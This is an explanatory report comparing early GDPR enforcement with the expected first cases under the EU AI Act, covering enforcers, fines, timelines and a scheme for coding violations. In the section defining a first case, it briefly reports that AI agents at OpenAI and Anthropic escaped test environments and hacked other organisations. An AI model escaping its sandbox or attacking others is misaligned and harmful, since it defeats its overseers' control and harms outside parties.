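# What early GDPR enforcement predicts about the first AI Act cases

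## The two laws and who enforces them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of information about people, has applied since 25 May 2018. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its duties start to apply in stages between 2025 and 2028. Both laws bind companies directly in all 27 member states, reach companies outside the EU that serve people inside it, and let public authorities fine a company a percentage of its worldwide turnover.

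Authorities have worked with the GDPR for more than eight years, while the AI Act has only just reached the stage the GDPR reached in 2018. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to punish makers of general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots) on 2 August 2026, and by 6 December it had fined none of them. The early GDPR cases are the obvious place to look for hints about which companies and failings the first AI Act cases will concern. How reliable those hints are depends partly on how similar the two laws are.

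### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. An organisation needs one of six legal bases to use such data, including the person's consent, a contract with the person that requires the data, and a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not outweigh. An online shop can rely on the contract to use a customer's address for delivery, but it needs another basis to pass the address to an advertiser. The organisation must also tell people what it does with their data and keep the data secure in proportion to the risk. If data is leaked or lost, the organisation must notify the authorities, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also warn the people affected.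 It must keep written records of how it uses data, though firms with fewer than 250 staff are sometimes exempt.

Few of these duties were new in 2018. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025; first published in 2019) describes the GDPR as a refinement of a 1995 directive that few companies obeyed because the fines were so small. In 2017 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Facebook €150,000, the most it could impose, for tracking users for advertising. The GDPR raised the fines and gave authorities better means of finding breaches.

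### Data protection authorities and the one-stop shop

Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent public body that enforces the GDPR on its territory. An authority can demand information, audit a company's use of data and enter its premises. When it finds a breach, it can reprimand the company, order it to change its practices, ban the use of the data or impose a fine. It can combine a fine with the other measures.

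Authorities cannot freely choose their cases. Anyone who thinks an organisation has misused their data can complain to the authority where they live, where they work or where the alleged misuse took place, and non-profit groups can complain on people's behalf. The authority must investigate each complaint "to the extent appropriate", and a complainant who hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court. The 72-hour rule adds to authorities' work by requiring companies to report their own data breaches. Authorities can also open investigations on their own initiative.

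Cross-border cases follow the one-stop shop rule. If a company serves customers across the EU from a head office in Dublin, the Irish authority leads on its cross-border use of data, and the company deals only with that authority, even if the complaint came from Vienna. The lead authority must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which the heads of the national authorities sit. The Board decides it by a binding vote, with a two-thirds majority within a month (two months in complex cases) or a simple majority if that fails. National authorities handle matters that affect only their own country, and in an emergency any of them can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. Several of the largest technology companies have their EU head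 offices in Ireland or Luxembourg, so much of the most important work falls to the authorities of these two small countries, and it has moved slowly.

### The two levels of GDPR fine

The GDPR sets two maximum fines. The lower is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers breaches of duties such as securing data, reporting data breaches, keeping records and appointing a data protection officer (an employee or contractor who monitors compliance). The upper maximum is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. It covers using data without a legal basis, failing to inform people or respect their other rights, sending data out of the EU unlawfully and disobeying an authority's order.

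Roughly, organisational failings carry the lower maximum fine and direct wrongs to people carry the upper one. Security can fall under either. The detailed duty to protect data, in Article 32, carries the lower maximum, but Article 5 lists security among the law's basic principles, and breaching those carries the upper one. An authority can therefore often treat the same leak as a breach of either article, which matters when counting early cases by type.

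At both levels, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. For an upper-level breach, a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €2 billion, while a firm with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to a whole year's sales. In setting the actual fine, authorities must weigh how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted on purpose, and how well it cooperated. Hoofnagle and colleagues expected authorities to keep the very large fines for serious wrongdoing rather than small imperfections. Each member state also decides whether its authority may fine public bodies.

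### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act borrows more from product safety law, the rules that keep dangerous toys and machines off the market, than from data protection law. Most of its duties fall on providers or deployers, as defined in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The Act does not cover military uses, private non-professional use, or systems that exist only for scientific research.

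Article 5 bans some practices outright, such as building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work other than for medical or safety reasons. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, added two more bans. One covers AI systems, often called "nudification" apps, that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

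The new bans cover more than apps built to make such material. A provider also breaks the law if its general image generator produces the material in a foreseeable and reproducible way and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or refusal training. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system in order to make the material. A mainstream AI company that never meant to offer nudification could therefore face the heaviest fines in the Act, and the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were adequate.

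High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Some are high-risk because they are used in a field listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education, policing or credit. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, gives the example of systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

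Article 50 contains the labelling and disclosure duties, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini sums up in four parts. People must be told when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, such as a watermark. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose it, and the same goes for some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Deployers of systems that read emotions or sort people by their biometric features must inform the people exposed to them.

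The last group of duties concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models count as carrying "systemic risk", and their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

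### Who enforces the AI Act

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a March briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the arrangement as a hybrid. National market surveillance authorities, which many member states were late to name, check AI systems much as their counterparts check toys or machines. Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The Act has no one-stop shop, so no national authority takes the lead for a company that sells its system in several countries.

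The Omnibus then moved much of the enforcement work to Brussels. The AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. National authorities keep some sensitive areas even where the company makes both model and system, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police forces, border agencies and certain financial institutions.

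A company such as OpenAI answers to the AI Office for both its models and the chatbot it builds on them. A hospital or retailer that uses the chatbot answers to its national authority for its own conduct. If a national authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months. The best-known AI companies therefore have one enforcer, whereas under the GDPR they would have had a lead authority, other authorities that could object, and a board to settle disputes between them.

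### Maximum fines

The AI Act's penalty articles, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, set a maximum fine for prohibited practices of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is nearly double the GDPR's highest maximum fine. Breaches of the high-risk and disclosure duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries up to €7.5 million or 1%.

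Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies whether the provider breaks a duty or fails to hand over documents the Commission has asked for. Refusing an information request is therefore punishable in itself, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* the day after the powers began. When supervising AI systems, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies.

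Maximum fines for small and medium-sized firms are much lower under the AI Act than under the GDPR, because the AI Act caps them at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. A firm with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000 for a disclosure breach and €1.4 million for a prohibited practice, compared with €20 million for an upper-level GDPR breach. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-firm category, but not for prohibited practices.

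### When the duties apply and when someone can punish a breach

Some duties take effect before authorities can fine companies for ignoring them. The table combines the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the enforcers and fines above.

| Duties | Who enforces them | Maximum fine (higher figure, except for smaller firms) | Apply from | Punishable from |
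|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | National authorities; AI Office for systems in its charge | €35 million or 7% | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on nudification and child sexual abuse material | Same | €35 million or 7% | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Labelling and disclosure | Same | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking by systems already on the market) | Same dates |
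| General-purpose models | AI Office only | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) | 2 August 2026 (2 August 2027 for those older models) |
| High-risk systems in listed fields (Annex III) | National authorities; AI Office for systems in its charge | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

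The gap was widest for the original prohibitions, which bound companies for eighteen months before the Commission's date for the start of enforcement. For general-purpose models it was exactly a year, which the law firm CMS says was to give providers time to adapt. A provider with no training-data summary in September 2025 was breaking the law but risked a fine only if the summary was still missing in August 2026. The later date for older models applies only to those on the market before 2 August 2025, so the large AI companies can be fined over all their newest models.

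The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them because the technical standards companies need to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities. Even after the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Much of the Act's text concerns high-risk systems, but nobody can bring a case about those requirements before December 2027. Any earlier case must concern the prohibitions, the disclosure duties, the rules on general-purpose models, or a company's failure to cooperate with an investigation into one of these.

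## Defining a first case and sorting violations into types

By 6 December 2026, people could already disagree about whether the first AI Act case had begun. That summer, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) both use the word "investigating". An Italian headline, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico), announced that the Commission was opening an investigation. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that it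 had "only sent requests for information".

A usable forecast of the first AI Act case has to name the event, the authority and the date. A prediction of "a first AI Act case in 2026" could be judged right from the October headlines or wrong from the spokesperson's words. Even a prediction of formal proceedings in 2026 might be right or wrong by a few weeks, because Bloomberg's sources expected them in December or January.

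### The ladder of events

A case can pass through six events, and any of them could reasonably count as "the first case". The definitions below apply to the Commission and to national authorities.

| Event | What has to happen | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | An authority formally asks a company for documents or answers under the AI Act | A complaint, a whistleblower's report or an informal talk with the company |
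| Formal proceedings | The authority opens a case against a named company over a suspected breach | News that the authority is preparing to open one |
| Preliminary findings | The authority tells the company which breaches it believes it has found, so that the company can reply | Criticism in a speech or an interview |
| Decision | The authority rules that the company broke the Act | A decision to close the case or to accept the company's promises |
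| Fine | The authority orders the company to pay a sum as punishment | Daily penalties that only press the company to comply |
| Fine that survives appeal | A court upholds at least part of the fine, or the time for an appeal runs out | A fine still before the courts |

Cases do not always go through every stage in order. Under the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the AI Office can demand information about an AI system before it opens an investigation, and many requests will lead to no further action. Once an investigation is open, the company can offer commitments. If the AI Office accepts them, it makes them binding and ends the case without ruling that anyone broke the law. The AI Office can also rule that a company broke the law without fining it. If it does impose a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

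The formal opening of a case is harder to identify for providers of general-purpose models. The Act's articles on supervising these providers cover requests for information, model evaluations, and orders to change or withdraw a model, but they do not describe how a case opens. For these providers, the formal opening is taken here to be the Commission's announcement that it has opened proceedings.

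### The Commission and the national authorities

The two tracks need separate forecasts because the date of the first case on one does little to predict the date of the first on the other. A national market surveillance authority that has reason to think an AI system is dangerous must examine it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority restricts or bans the system in its country and notifies the Commission and the other member states. A first national case could therefore be an order to withdraw a product, with no fine. Such an order counts as a decision because the authority has found a breach.

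The tracks may also start on different dates. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has had full power to fine since August 2025, a year before the Commission, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026).

National cases are also easier to miss because they are spread across 27 countries. In March 2026, Marcelin counted only eight of those countries on the Commission's list of national contact points. In some countries a court, not the authority, may impose the fine. Member states must report their fines to the Commission, but only once a year.

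### How to code a violation

To learn from the GDPR what kind of failing regulators pursue first, one needs categories that work for both laws. Three questions, asked in order, sort a breach:

1. Did the company do something the law forbids, or fail to protect people from a risk the law told it to control? If so, the breach is substantive.
2. If not, did it fail to tell the public, its users or the people affected something they had a right to know? If so, it is a transparency violation.
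3. If neither, the failing concerns paperwork or dealings with authorities and other companies, and it is procedural.

Under the GDPR, for example, poor security is a substantive violation, a missing privacy notice is a transparency violation, and reporting a data breach late is a procedural violation.

The AI Act also sorts violations, but more roughly. Article 83 lists cases of "formal non-compliance", such as missing registration or technical documentation. When a national authority restricts a system, it must say whether the reason is a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a flaw in the technical standards or a breach of Article 50. But the high-risk requirements include both documents and real safeguards, so the table separates the two.

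| Article | Duty | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Avoid the prohibited practices | Substantive |
| 9, 10, 14, 15 | High-risk systems: manage risks, use suitable data, allow human oversight, ensure accuracy and security | Substantive |
| 11, 12 | High-risk systems: keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs | Procedural |
| 13 | High-risk systems: give deployers instructions for use | Procedural |
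| 22, 54 | Providers outside the EU: appoint a representative inside it | Procedural |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems: follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system | Substantive |
| 26(7), 26(11) | Deployers of high-risk systems: tell workers and people subject to its decisions | Transparency |
| 43, 47–49 | High-risk systems: complete the conformity assessment, sign the declaration, add the CE mark, register | Procedural |
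| 50 | Disclose chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition; mark AI-generated content | Transparency |
| 53(1)(a), (b) | General-purpose models: keep documentation, inform companies that build on the model | Procedural |
| 53(1)(c) | General-purpose models: have a policy for complying with copyright law | Procedural if there is no policy; substantive if the provider does not follow it |
| 53(1)(d) | General-purpose models: publish a summary of the training data | Transparency |
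| 55(1)(a), (b), (d) | Models with systemic risk: evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against cyberattack | Substantive |
| 55(1)(c), 73 | Report serious incidents | Procedural |
| 75a, 91, 92 | Answer the Commission's requests, give access to models | Procedural |

If a company disobeys an order to fix something, the breach has the same type as the duty the order enforces. For example, ignoring an order to reduce a systemic risk is a substantive violation, while ignoring an order to complete a file is a procedural one.

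Some of these choices are debatable. The classification of the training-data summary is the most likely to matter. Because the summary is a document, someone could fairly code its absence as procedural. It counts as transparency here because the provider owes it to the public, including authors who want to know whether a company trained on their work. The Commission's first requests went to more than thirty AI providers and had two strands, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post from TIC's en la Web. One concerned the safety of the most advanced models. The other concerned copyright and transparency, and was aimed especially at providers that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary. If a first fine came out of the second strand, its type could depend on how the table classifies a missing summary.

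### One company, three answers

Real decisions often cover several breaches. For example, a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion might run a companion chatbot that does not tell users it is a machine and presses pensioners in debt to keep buying paid messages. Article 5 prohibits such pressure if it distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause them significant harm. The company might also fail to reply when the AI Office asks about this.

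Coding the case depends on who made the model and what form the request took. The maker of the model determines the enforcer. We assume the company built its own, so the AI Office is in charge. For AI systems, the Act lets the AI Office send either a "simple request", which a company may lawfully ignore, or a request by formal decision, which it must answer. We assume the request was by formal decision.

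The AI Office could fine the company up to €140 million (7% of turnover) for the manipulation and up to €60 million (3%) for each of the other breaches. Suppose it can prove the manipulation only for a few hundred users over a few weeks, while the company ignored the Office's questions for a year. It imposes €10 million for the manipulation, €6 million for the missing disclosure and €14 million for the refusal to answer. The decision cites Article 5(1)(b) on exploiting vulnerable people, Article 50(1) on disclosure, Article 50(5) on making the disclosure clearly and in time, and Article 75a(3) on information requests.

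| Coding by | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious breach | Exploiting people in debt | Substantive |
| Largest part of the fine | €14 million of €30 million for not answering | Procedural |
| Provisions cited most often | Two of the four concern disclosure | Transparency |

Counting citations is the weakest method. Counting whole articles instead of paragraphs produces a three-way tie, and an official who drafts more thoroughly can change the result. The size of the fine for each breach is better evidence of what the authority cared about, but it is available only when the authority divides the total between breaches.

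Coding each case by its most serious breach is the best default because it works for almost any decision. Substantive breaches rank above transparency breaches, which rank above procedural ones. This method inflates the substantive category, since even a small substantive breach decides the type of a case that is mostly about something else. Recording every type of breach present, along with each type's share of the fine where the authority gives it, helps correct for this. The number of cases that include a procedural breach can then be much higher than the number of mainly procedural cases.

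A case's type depends only on the breaches the authority finds in its decision, so it is provisional until then. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as a failure of risk assessment, which would be a substantive violation. Legal experts doubted in October that the Act reaches that far, because it exempts research. If the Commission dropped that charge and fined one of the companies for an incomplete reply, the case would be procedural.

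### What counts as proof

An event counts once the authority has published it or a major news organisation has reported it from its own sources. Its date is the day the authority acted, even if the news came out later. A blog post is not enough, and neither is a headline, as the October coverage shows. The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic meet this standard because a spokesperson confirmed them to Bloomberg. The earlier requests, which TIC's en la Web says the Commission confirmed at a press briefing on 1 September, still need a better source.

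*AI*, a European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notice about Italy's case against Luka Inc., the company behind the chatbot Replika, is a good example of official proof. It gives the date of the decision (10 April 2025), the company, the outcome (a fine and an order to comply) and the six articles involved. All six are from the GDPR, so this is not an AI Act case, even though the product is an AI chatbot.

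For AI systems it supervises, the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, including the names of the parties and any penalties. If someone reports such a fine but the Office has published no decision, there is strong reason to doubt the report.

In February 2026 Praesum.ai, which publishes newsletters on AI governance, wrote in *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (2026) that on 14 February the Commission had fined a German insurer, a Dutch recruitment software firm and a Belgian public body a total of €18.4 million, supposedly for missing documentation and human oversight in high-risk systems. None of this fits the official record. The date was a Saturday, the Commission could not yet fine anyone, and the high-risk duties, which the European Union has since postponed, did not apply.

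Daily AI Shots' *EU AI Act Delivers First Enforcement Actions*, online by June 2026, reports that the AI Office fined three other companies €47 million, again over high-risk systems, and credits the story to the magazine Wired. The dates rule this out too. A few searches on 6 December found no such Wired story and no AI Act fine announced by an authority. AI Security Wire's *EU AI Act* described the AI Office's "first formal enforcement notices" in May, before the office could issue any. The confusion may sometimes start with a forecast. Velatir's *What the first EU AI Act fine will probably look like* opens by describing a €15 million Commission fine in 2027 as if it had already happened.

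These errors would bias a forecast toward paperwork violations. Praesum.ai concluded from its three cases that the first wave of enforcement targets "the worst documented" companies, not the worst offenders. Adding those cases to a list of AI Act cases would create seemingly strong but false evidence that regulators start with paperwork.

A reader cannot rule out every invented fine by its date. Spain's agency could impose fines from August 2025, so it could have fined someone for a prohibited practice that autumn, and a reader would have to check any report of such a fine with the agency.

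## What data protection authorities pursued in the first two years of the GDPR

From May 2018 to the spring of 2020, data protection authorities mostly fined organisations for using personal data without a valid legal basis, collecting or keeping too much of it, or protecting it badly. They fined organisations less often for failing to inform people, and rarely for missing paperwork alone. The invented AI Act fines, by contrast, suggest that regulators go after missing documents first.

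### Many cases and few fines

The European Data Protection Board's *First overview on the implementation of the GDPR*, published in early 2019, lists 206,326 cases reported by authorities in 31 countries over about nine months. Of these, 94,622 (46%) began with complaints and 64,684 (31%) with companies' notices of their own data breaches. The Board classed the remaining 47,020 as "other".

Few of these cases led to a fine. Authorities in only 11 countries had issued fines, which totaled €55,955,871. France's €50 million fine against Google made up 89% of that. *GDPR at One*, a review by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that the caseload had grown to 281,088 by the GDPR's first anniversary, but fines still came to only about €56 million.

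The share of cases that authorities had closed is less certain. The Register (2019) reported 52%, but the Board knew the status of only 72,883 cases, about a third of the total.

In *The GDPR*, a study from Berkeley's law school, Hilliard (2020) tried to find every fine made public by 31 March 2020 and found 311: 25 from 2018, 193 from 2019 and 93 from the first three months of 2020. The monthly rate more than quadrupled, from about 3.5 fines in 2018 to 16 in 2019. Hilliard describes the rise as nearly eightfold, but that compares the annual totals, and the GDPR applied for only seven months of 2018. Most fines were small, with a median of €3,200 in 2018, €11,380 in 2019 and €6,670 in early 2020.

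Even if all 311 fines had come from the first year's 281,088 cases, authorities would have issued only about one fine for every 900 cases. They also used milder measures. Most of the Austrian authority's decisions up to March 2019 were orders to put something right, according to the law firm Schönherr's *Austrian DPA case law since 25 May 2018* (2019). Under Austrian law the authority could in principle only warn a first-time offender, and Hungary had a similar rule. Fines therefore show what authorities thought worth punishing, which may differ from what they spent most of their time on.

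### The first fines

Portugal's authority, the CNPD, issued the first known GDPR fine on 17 July 2018, less than eight weeks after the regulation began to apply. It fined the Barreiro Montijo hospital centre €400,000. The hospital had 985 doctor accounts for 296 doctors, and doctors could open any patient's file whatever their specialty, according to press reports summarised in Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement*. Of the total, €300,000 was for giving staff too much access to records and €100,000 was for lacking proper security measures, according to *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal*, by the law firm Garrigues.

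The CNPD acted on a newspaper article, according to the National Law Review's *GDPR Enforcement Action That Did Not Involve a Data Breach*. Nobody had complained, and no data had leaked. The CNPD also found that the hospital had no written procedures for granting access. It punished the hospital for poor security and used the missing procedures as evidence. The IAPP's *Portuguese hospital fined 400,000 euros for GDPR violations* reports that the hospital argued the CNPD had no power to act because Portugal had not yet formally appointed it under the GDPR. The CNPD replied that existing Portuguese law already made it the national authority.

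Austria's first fine, on 12 September 2018, was more typical in size. It went to a sports betting café whose cameras filmed the parking and traffic areas outside as well as its entrance. According to the legal network Ius Laboris, the café also did not properly tell people about the cameras, kept recordings for more than the permitted 72 hours, and kept no logs of how it used the system. One small fine covered substantive, transparency and procedural breaches. According to the authority's summary in the EDPB's *First Austrian Fine* (2018), the café had used the cameras since at least March 2018, before the GDPR applied.

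Enforcement Tracker, a public database of GDPR fines run by the law firm CMS, lists an Austrian fine of €4,800 in its entry *Betting place*. It also lists three smaller Austrian fines from 2018, for a dashcam (*Private car owner*), cameras at a home (*Private person*) and cameras in a restaurant (*Kebab restaurant*). Ius Laboris' *Austria* (2019), however, reports only three Austrian fines as of May 2019, all for video surveillance, so the two sources disagree on the number.

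Other early fines concerned people's access to information. Daily News Hungary's *First GDPR violation fine imposed in Hungary* describes a man who asked a company for a copy of security footage of him at its reception. He complained to the Hungarian authority, which fined the company one million forints. In Portugal, the CNPD's next three fines also concerned access to data or missing information, according to the law firm Andersen's *GDPR Implementation and Enforcement*.

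The table uses the coding rules from the previous section, which set each case's main type by its most serious breach. Details of the Swedish, German, Italian and Czech fines come from Hilliard, and those of the Austrian Post fine come from a law firm's account on the privacy blog PogoWasRight. A dash marks a case whose trigger is unclear from these accounts.

| Date | Organisation | What went wrong | Type | Trigger | Fine |
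|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2018 | Barreiro Montijo hospital, Portugal | Staff could open too many patient files | Substantive | Newspaper article | €400,000 |
| 12 September 2018 | Betting café, Austria | Cameras filmed public areas; poor notice; no logs | Substantive (also transparency and procedural) | – | €4,800 |
| 27 September 2018 | Car owner, Austria | Unlawful dashcam | Substantive | – | €300 |
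| 2018 | Kebab restaurant, Austria | Unlawful cameras; too little information; recordings kept too long | Substantive (also transparency) | – | €1,800 |
| December 2018 | Unnamed company, Hungary | Breached a man's right to a recording of himself | Transparency | Complaint | About €3,100 |
| 20 December 2018 | Private person, Austria | Home cameras filmed shared areas | Substantive (also transparency) | – | €2,200 |
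| 21 January 2019 | Google, France | Invalid consent for personalised advertising; unclear information | Substantive (also transparency) | Group complaints | €50 million |
| 2019 | Unnamed company, Portugal | Breached a person's right of access | Transparency | – | €20,000 |
| 2019 | Two unnamed companies, Portugal | Did not give people required information | Transparency | – | €2,000 each |
| August 2019 | School, Sweden | Used facial recognition to record attendance | Substantive | – | €18,630 |
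| 29 October 2019 | Austrian Post | Sold data on customers' supposed political leanings | Substantive | – | €18 million |
| December 2019 | 1&1, telecoms company, Germany | Poor security | Substantive | – | €9.55 million |
| February 2020 | TIM, telecoms company, Italy | Marketing breaches; poor security | Substantive | – | €27.8 million |
| By March 2020 | Employer, Czech Republic | Left a former employee's data on its Facebook page | Substantive | – | €388 |

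Of these 15 fines, 11 were for substantive breaches, four were for transparency breaches, and none was mainly procedural. The list is not a random sample. It includes the fines that lawyers and journalists wrote about, and it has four small ones from Austria but none from Spain, which imposed 100 of the 311 fines that Hilliard found.

The table leaves out two famous cases, British Airways and the hotel chain Marriott. In July 2019 the British authority announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million and Marriott about $123 million over data breaches. By the definitions used here, those announcements were preliminary findings. The authority imposed much smaller fines in October 2020, after the two-year period.

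### The Google case

The first large GDPR case was against Google, and the French authority, the CNIL, built it in eight months. Two non-profit groups had complaints ready when the GDPR took effect. The Austrian group None Of Your Business (noyb) complained to the CNIL on 25 May 2018, the first day, and the French group La Quadrature du Net followed on 28 May. Together they represented 9,974 people, according to the CNIL's full decision, *Délibération n°SAN-2019-001 du 21 janvier 2019* (2019).

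Noyb argued that Android users had to accept Google's privacy policy and terms to use their phones. La Quadrature du Net argued that, whatever device people used, Google had no valid legal basis for analysing their behaviour and targeting advertisements at them.

#### Why France and not Ireland

Google's European headquarters are in Dublin, so Ireland might have been expected to lead the case under the one-stop shop rule. On 1 June the CNIL sent the complaints to the other authorities to work out who should lead. That depended on whether Google had a "main establishment" in the EU.

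Google argued that its Irish company was its main establishment in the EU. The company had been Google's European head office since 2003, employed more than 3,600 people and signed the advertising contracts with EU customers. The CNIL replied that a main establishment must have the power to decide why and how Google uses the data at issue. Google's American company developed Android, and the privacy policy of May 2018 did not name the Irish company as the decision-maker. The Irish authority also said, in *The Irish Times* that August, that it was not Google's lead authority. Because Google had no main establishment in the EU, each national authority could act on its own territory.

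Google was already moving responsibility for European users' data to Dublin when the CNIL issued its decision, and the change took effect the next day, 22 January 2019. If Google had made the move before the complaints arrived, Ireland would probably have led the case, and Irish-led cases took much longer. The Council of State (2020), France's highest administrative court, confirmed that the CNIL had been competent to decide the case.

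#### From inspection to fine

The CNIL inspected Google's services online on 21 September 2018. Its inspectors followed the steps a user takes to set up an Android phone and create a Google account, and read the documents that user would see. On 22 October the member of the CNIL in charge of the case, François Pellegrini, proposed a public fine of €50 million. Google twice sent written replies and asked for more time. The CNIL's sanctions committee postponed the hearing by five days, heard Google on 15 January 2019 and imposed the proposed fine on 21 January.

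The CNIL's English statement, *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (EDPB, 2019), describes the two kinds of breach the committee found. The first concerned the information Google gave users. Google had spread essential facts across several documents, and users sometimes needed five or six clicks to find them. Its explanations of why it used data were too vague, and it did not say how long it would keep some of the data.

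The second breach concerned consent, which was Google's legal basis for personalised advertising. Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific and unambiguous. Because the information was scattered, users could not know how many Google services would combine their data. Google hid the advertising setting behind a "More options" button and ticked the box in advance. To create an account, users had to accept all of Google's uses of their data at once, from advertising to speech recognition.

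Google called the fine disproportionate and argued that a formal warning would have given it a chance to comply. It also said that the inspectors' scenario matched only 7% of its users. The committee answered that 7% was still a very large number of people and that the CNIL's president could seek a fine without first issuing a warning. It stressed that the breaches were continuing, and that the data revealed a great deal about people's lives and earned Google money.

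Google's fine was a record, but it was 1.3% of the legal maximum. The committee put Google's 2017 turnover at about €96 billion, and the law allowed a fine of up to 4% of that, or about €3.8 billion. The fine was roughly 0.05% of turnover.

Hilliard notes that the CNIL treated smaller companies differently, closing three cases against small French advertising technology firms after asking them only to change how they collected consent. Hilliard reads this as a sign of national politics. The committee's reasons suggest another explanation, since they rest largely on the scale of Google's data use.

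Hilliard also estimates, from the rise in fines in early 2019, that authorities needed at least nine or ten months to investigate a case and issue a fine. The known dates suggest they could be faster. Google's case took eight months from the first complaint, and the Portuguese and Austrian authorities imposed their first fines within four months of the GDPR's start.

### What the statistical studies found

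Three groups of researchers counted the articles that authorities cited in early fines. They used different samples but reached similar results.

The most detailed analysis is *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020). It covers the 294 cases in the CMS database on 24 September 2020 that had an official document and complete data, 73% of the total. Ruohonen and Hjerppe translated the decisions into English by machine.

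Sixty-seven percent of the decisions cited Article 5, on basic principles, or Article 6, on legal bases, or both. Article 32, on security, came third. The duty to inform people when collecting their data (Article 13) appeared 31 times and the right of access (Article 15) 22 times. After more than two years, authorities had not cited Article 22 in any fine in the sample. That article gives people rights against important decisions made entirely by machine, and it is the part of the GDPR closest to the AI Act's subject.

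Ruohonen and Hjerppe then tested what explained the size of the fines. A regression using only the articles cited in each decision accounted for 14% of the variation between fines (an adjusted R² of 0.14). Adding the year, country and sector raised the figure to 51%. The sector made no significant difference on its own, so most of the improvement came from the country and year. Fines for poor security were only slightly larger than others. The country and year in which an authority imposed an early GDPR fine were a better guide to its size than the article the organisation had breached.

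The predictions were still rough. In *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020), an earlier study of 154 decisions, Ruohonen and Hjerppe reported average errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 on a logarithmic scale, so a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about four. Their later paper gives an average error of less than ten euros, but that figure appears to be an error on the logarithmic scale, not a sum of money.

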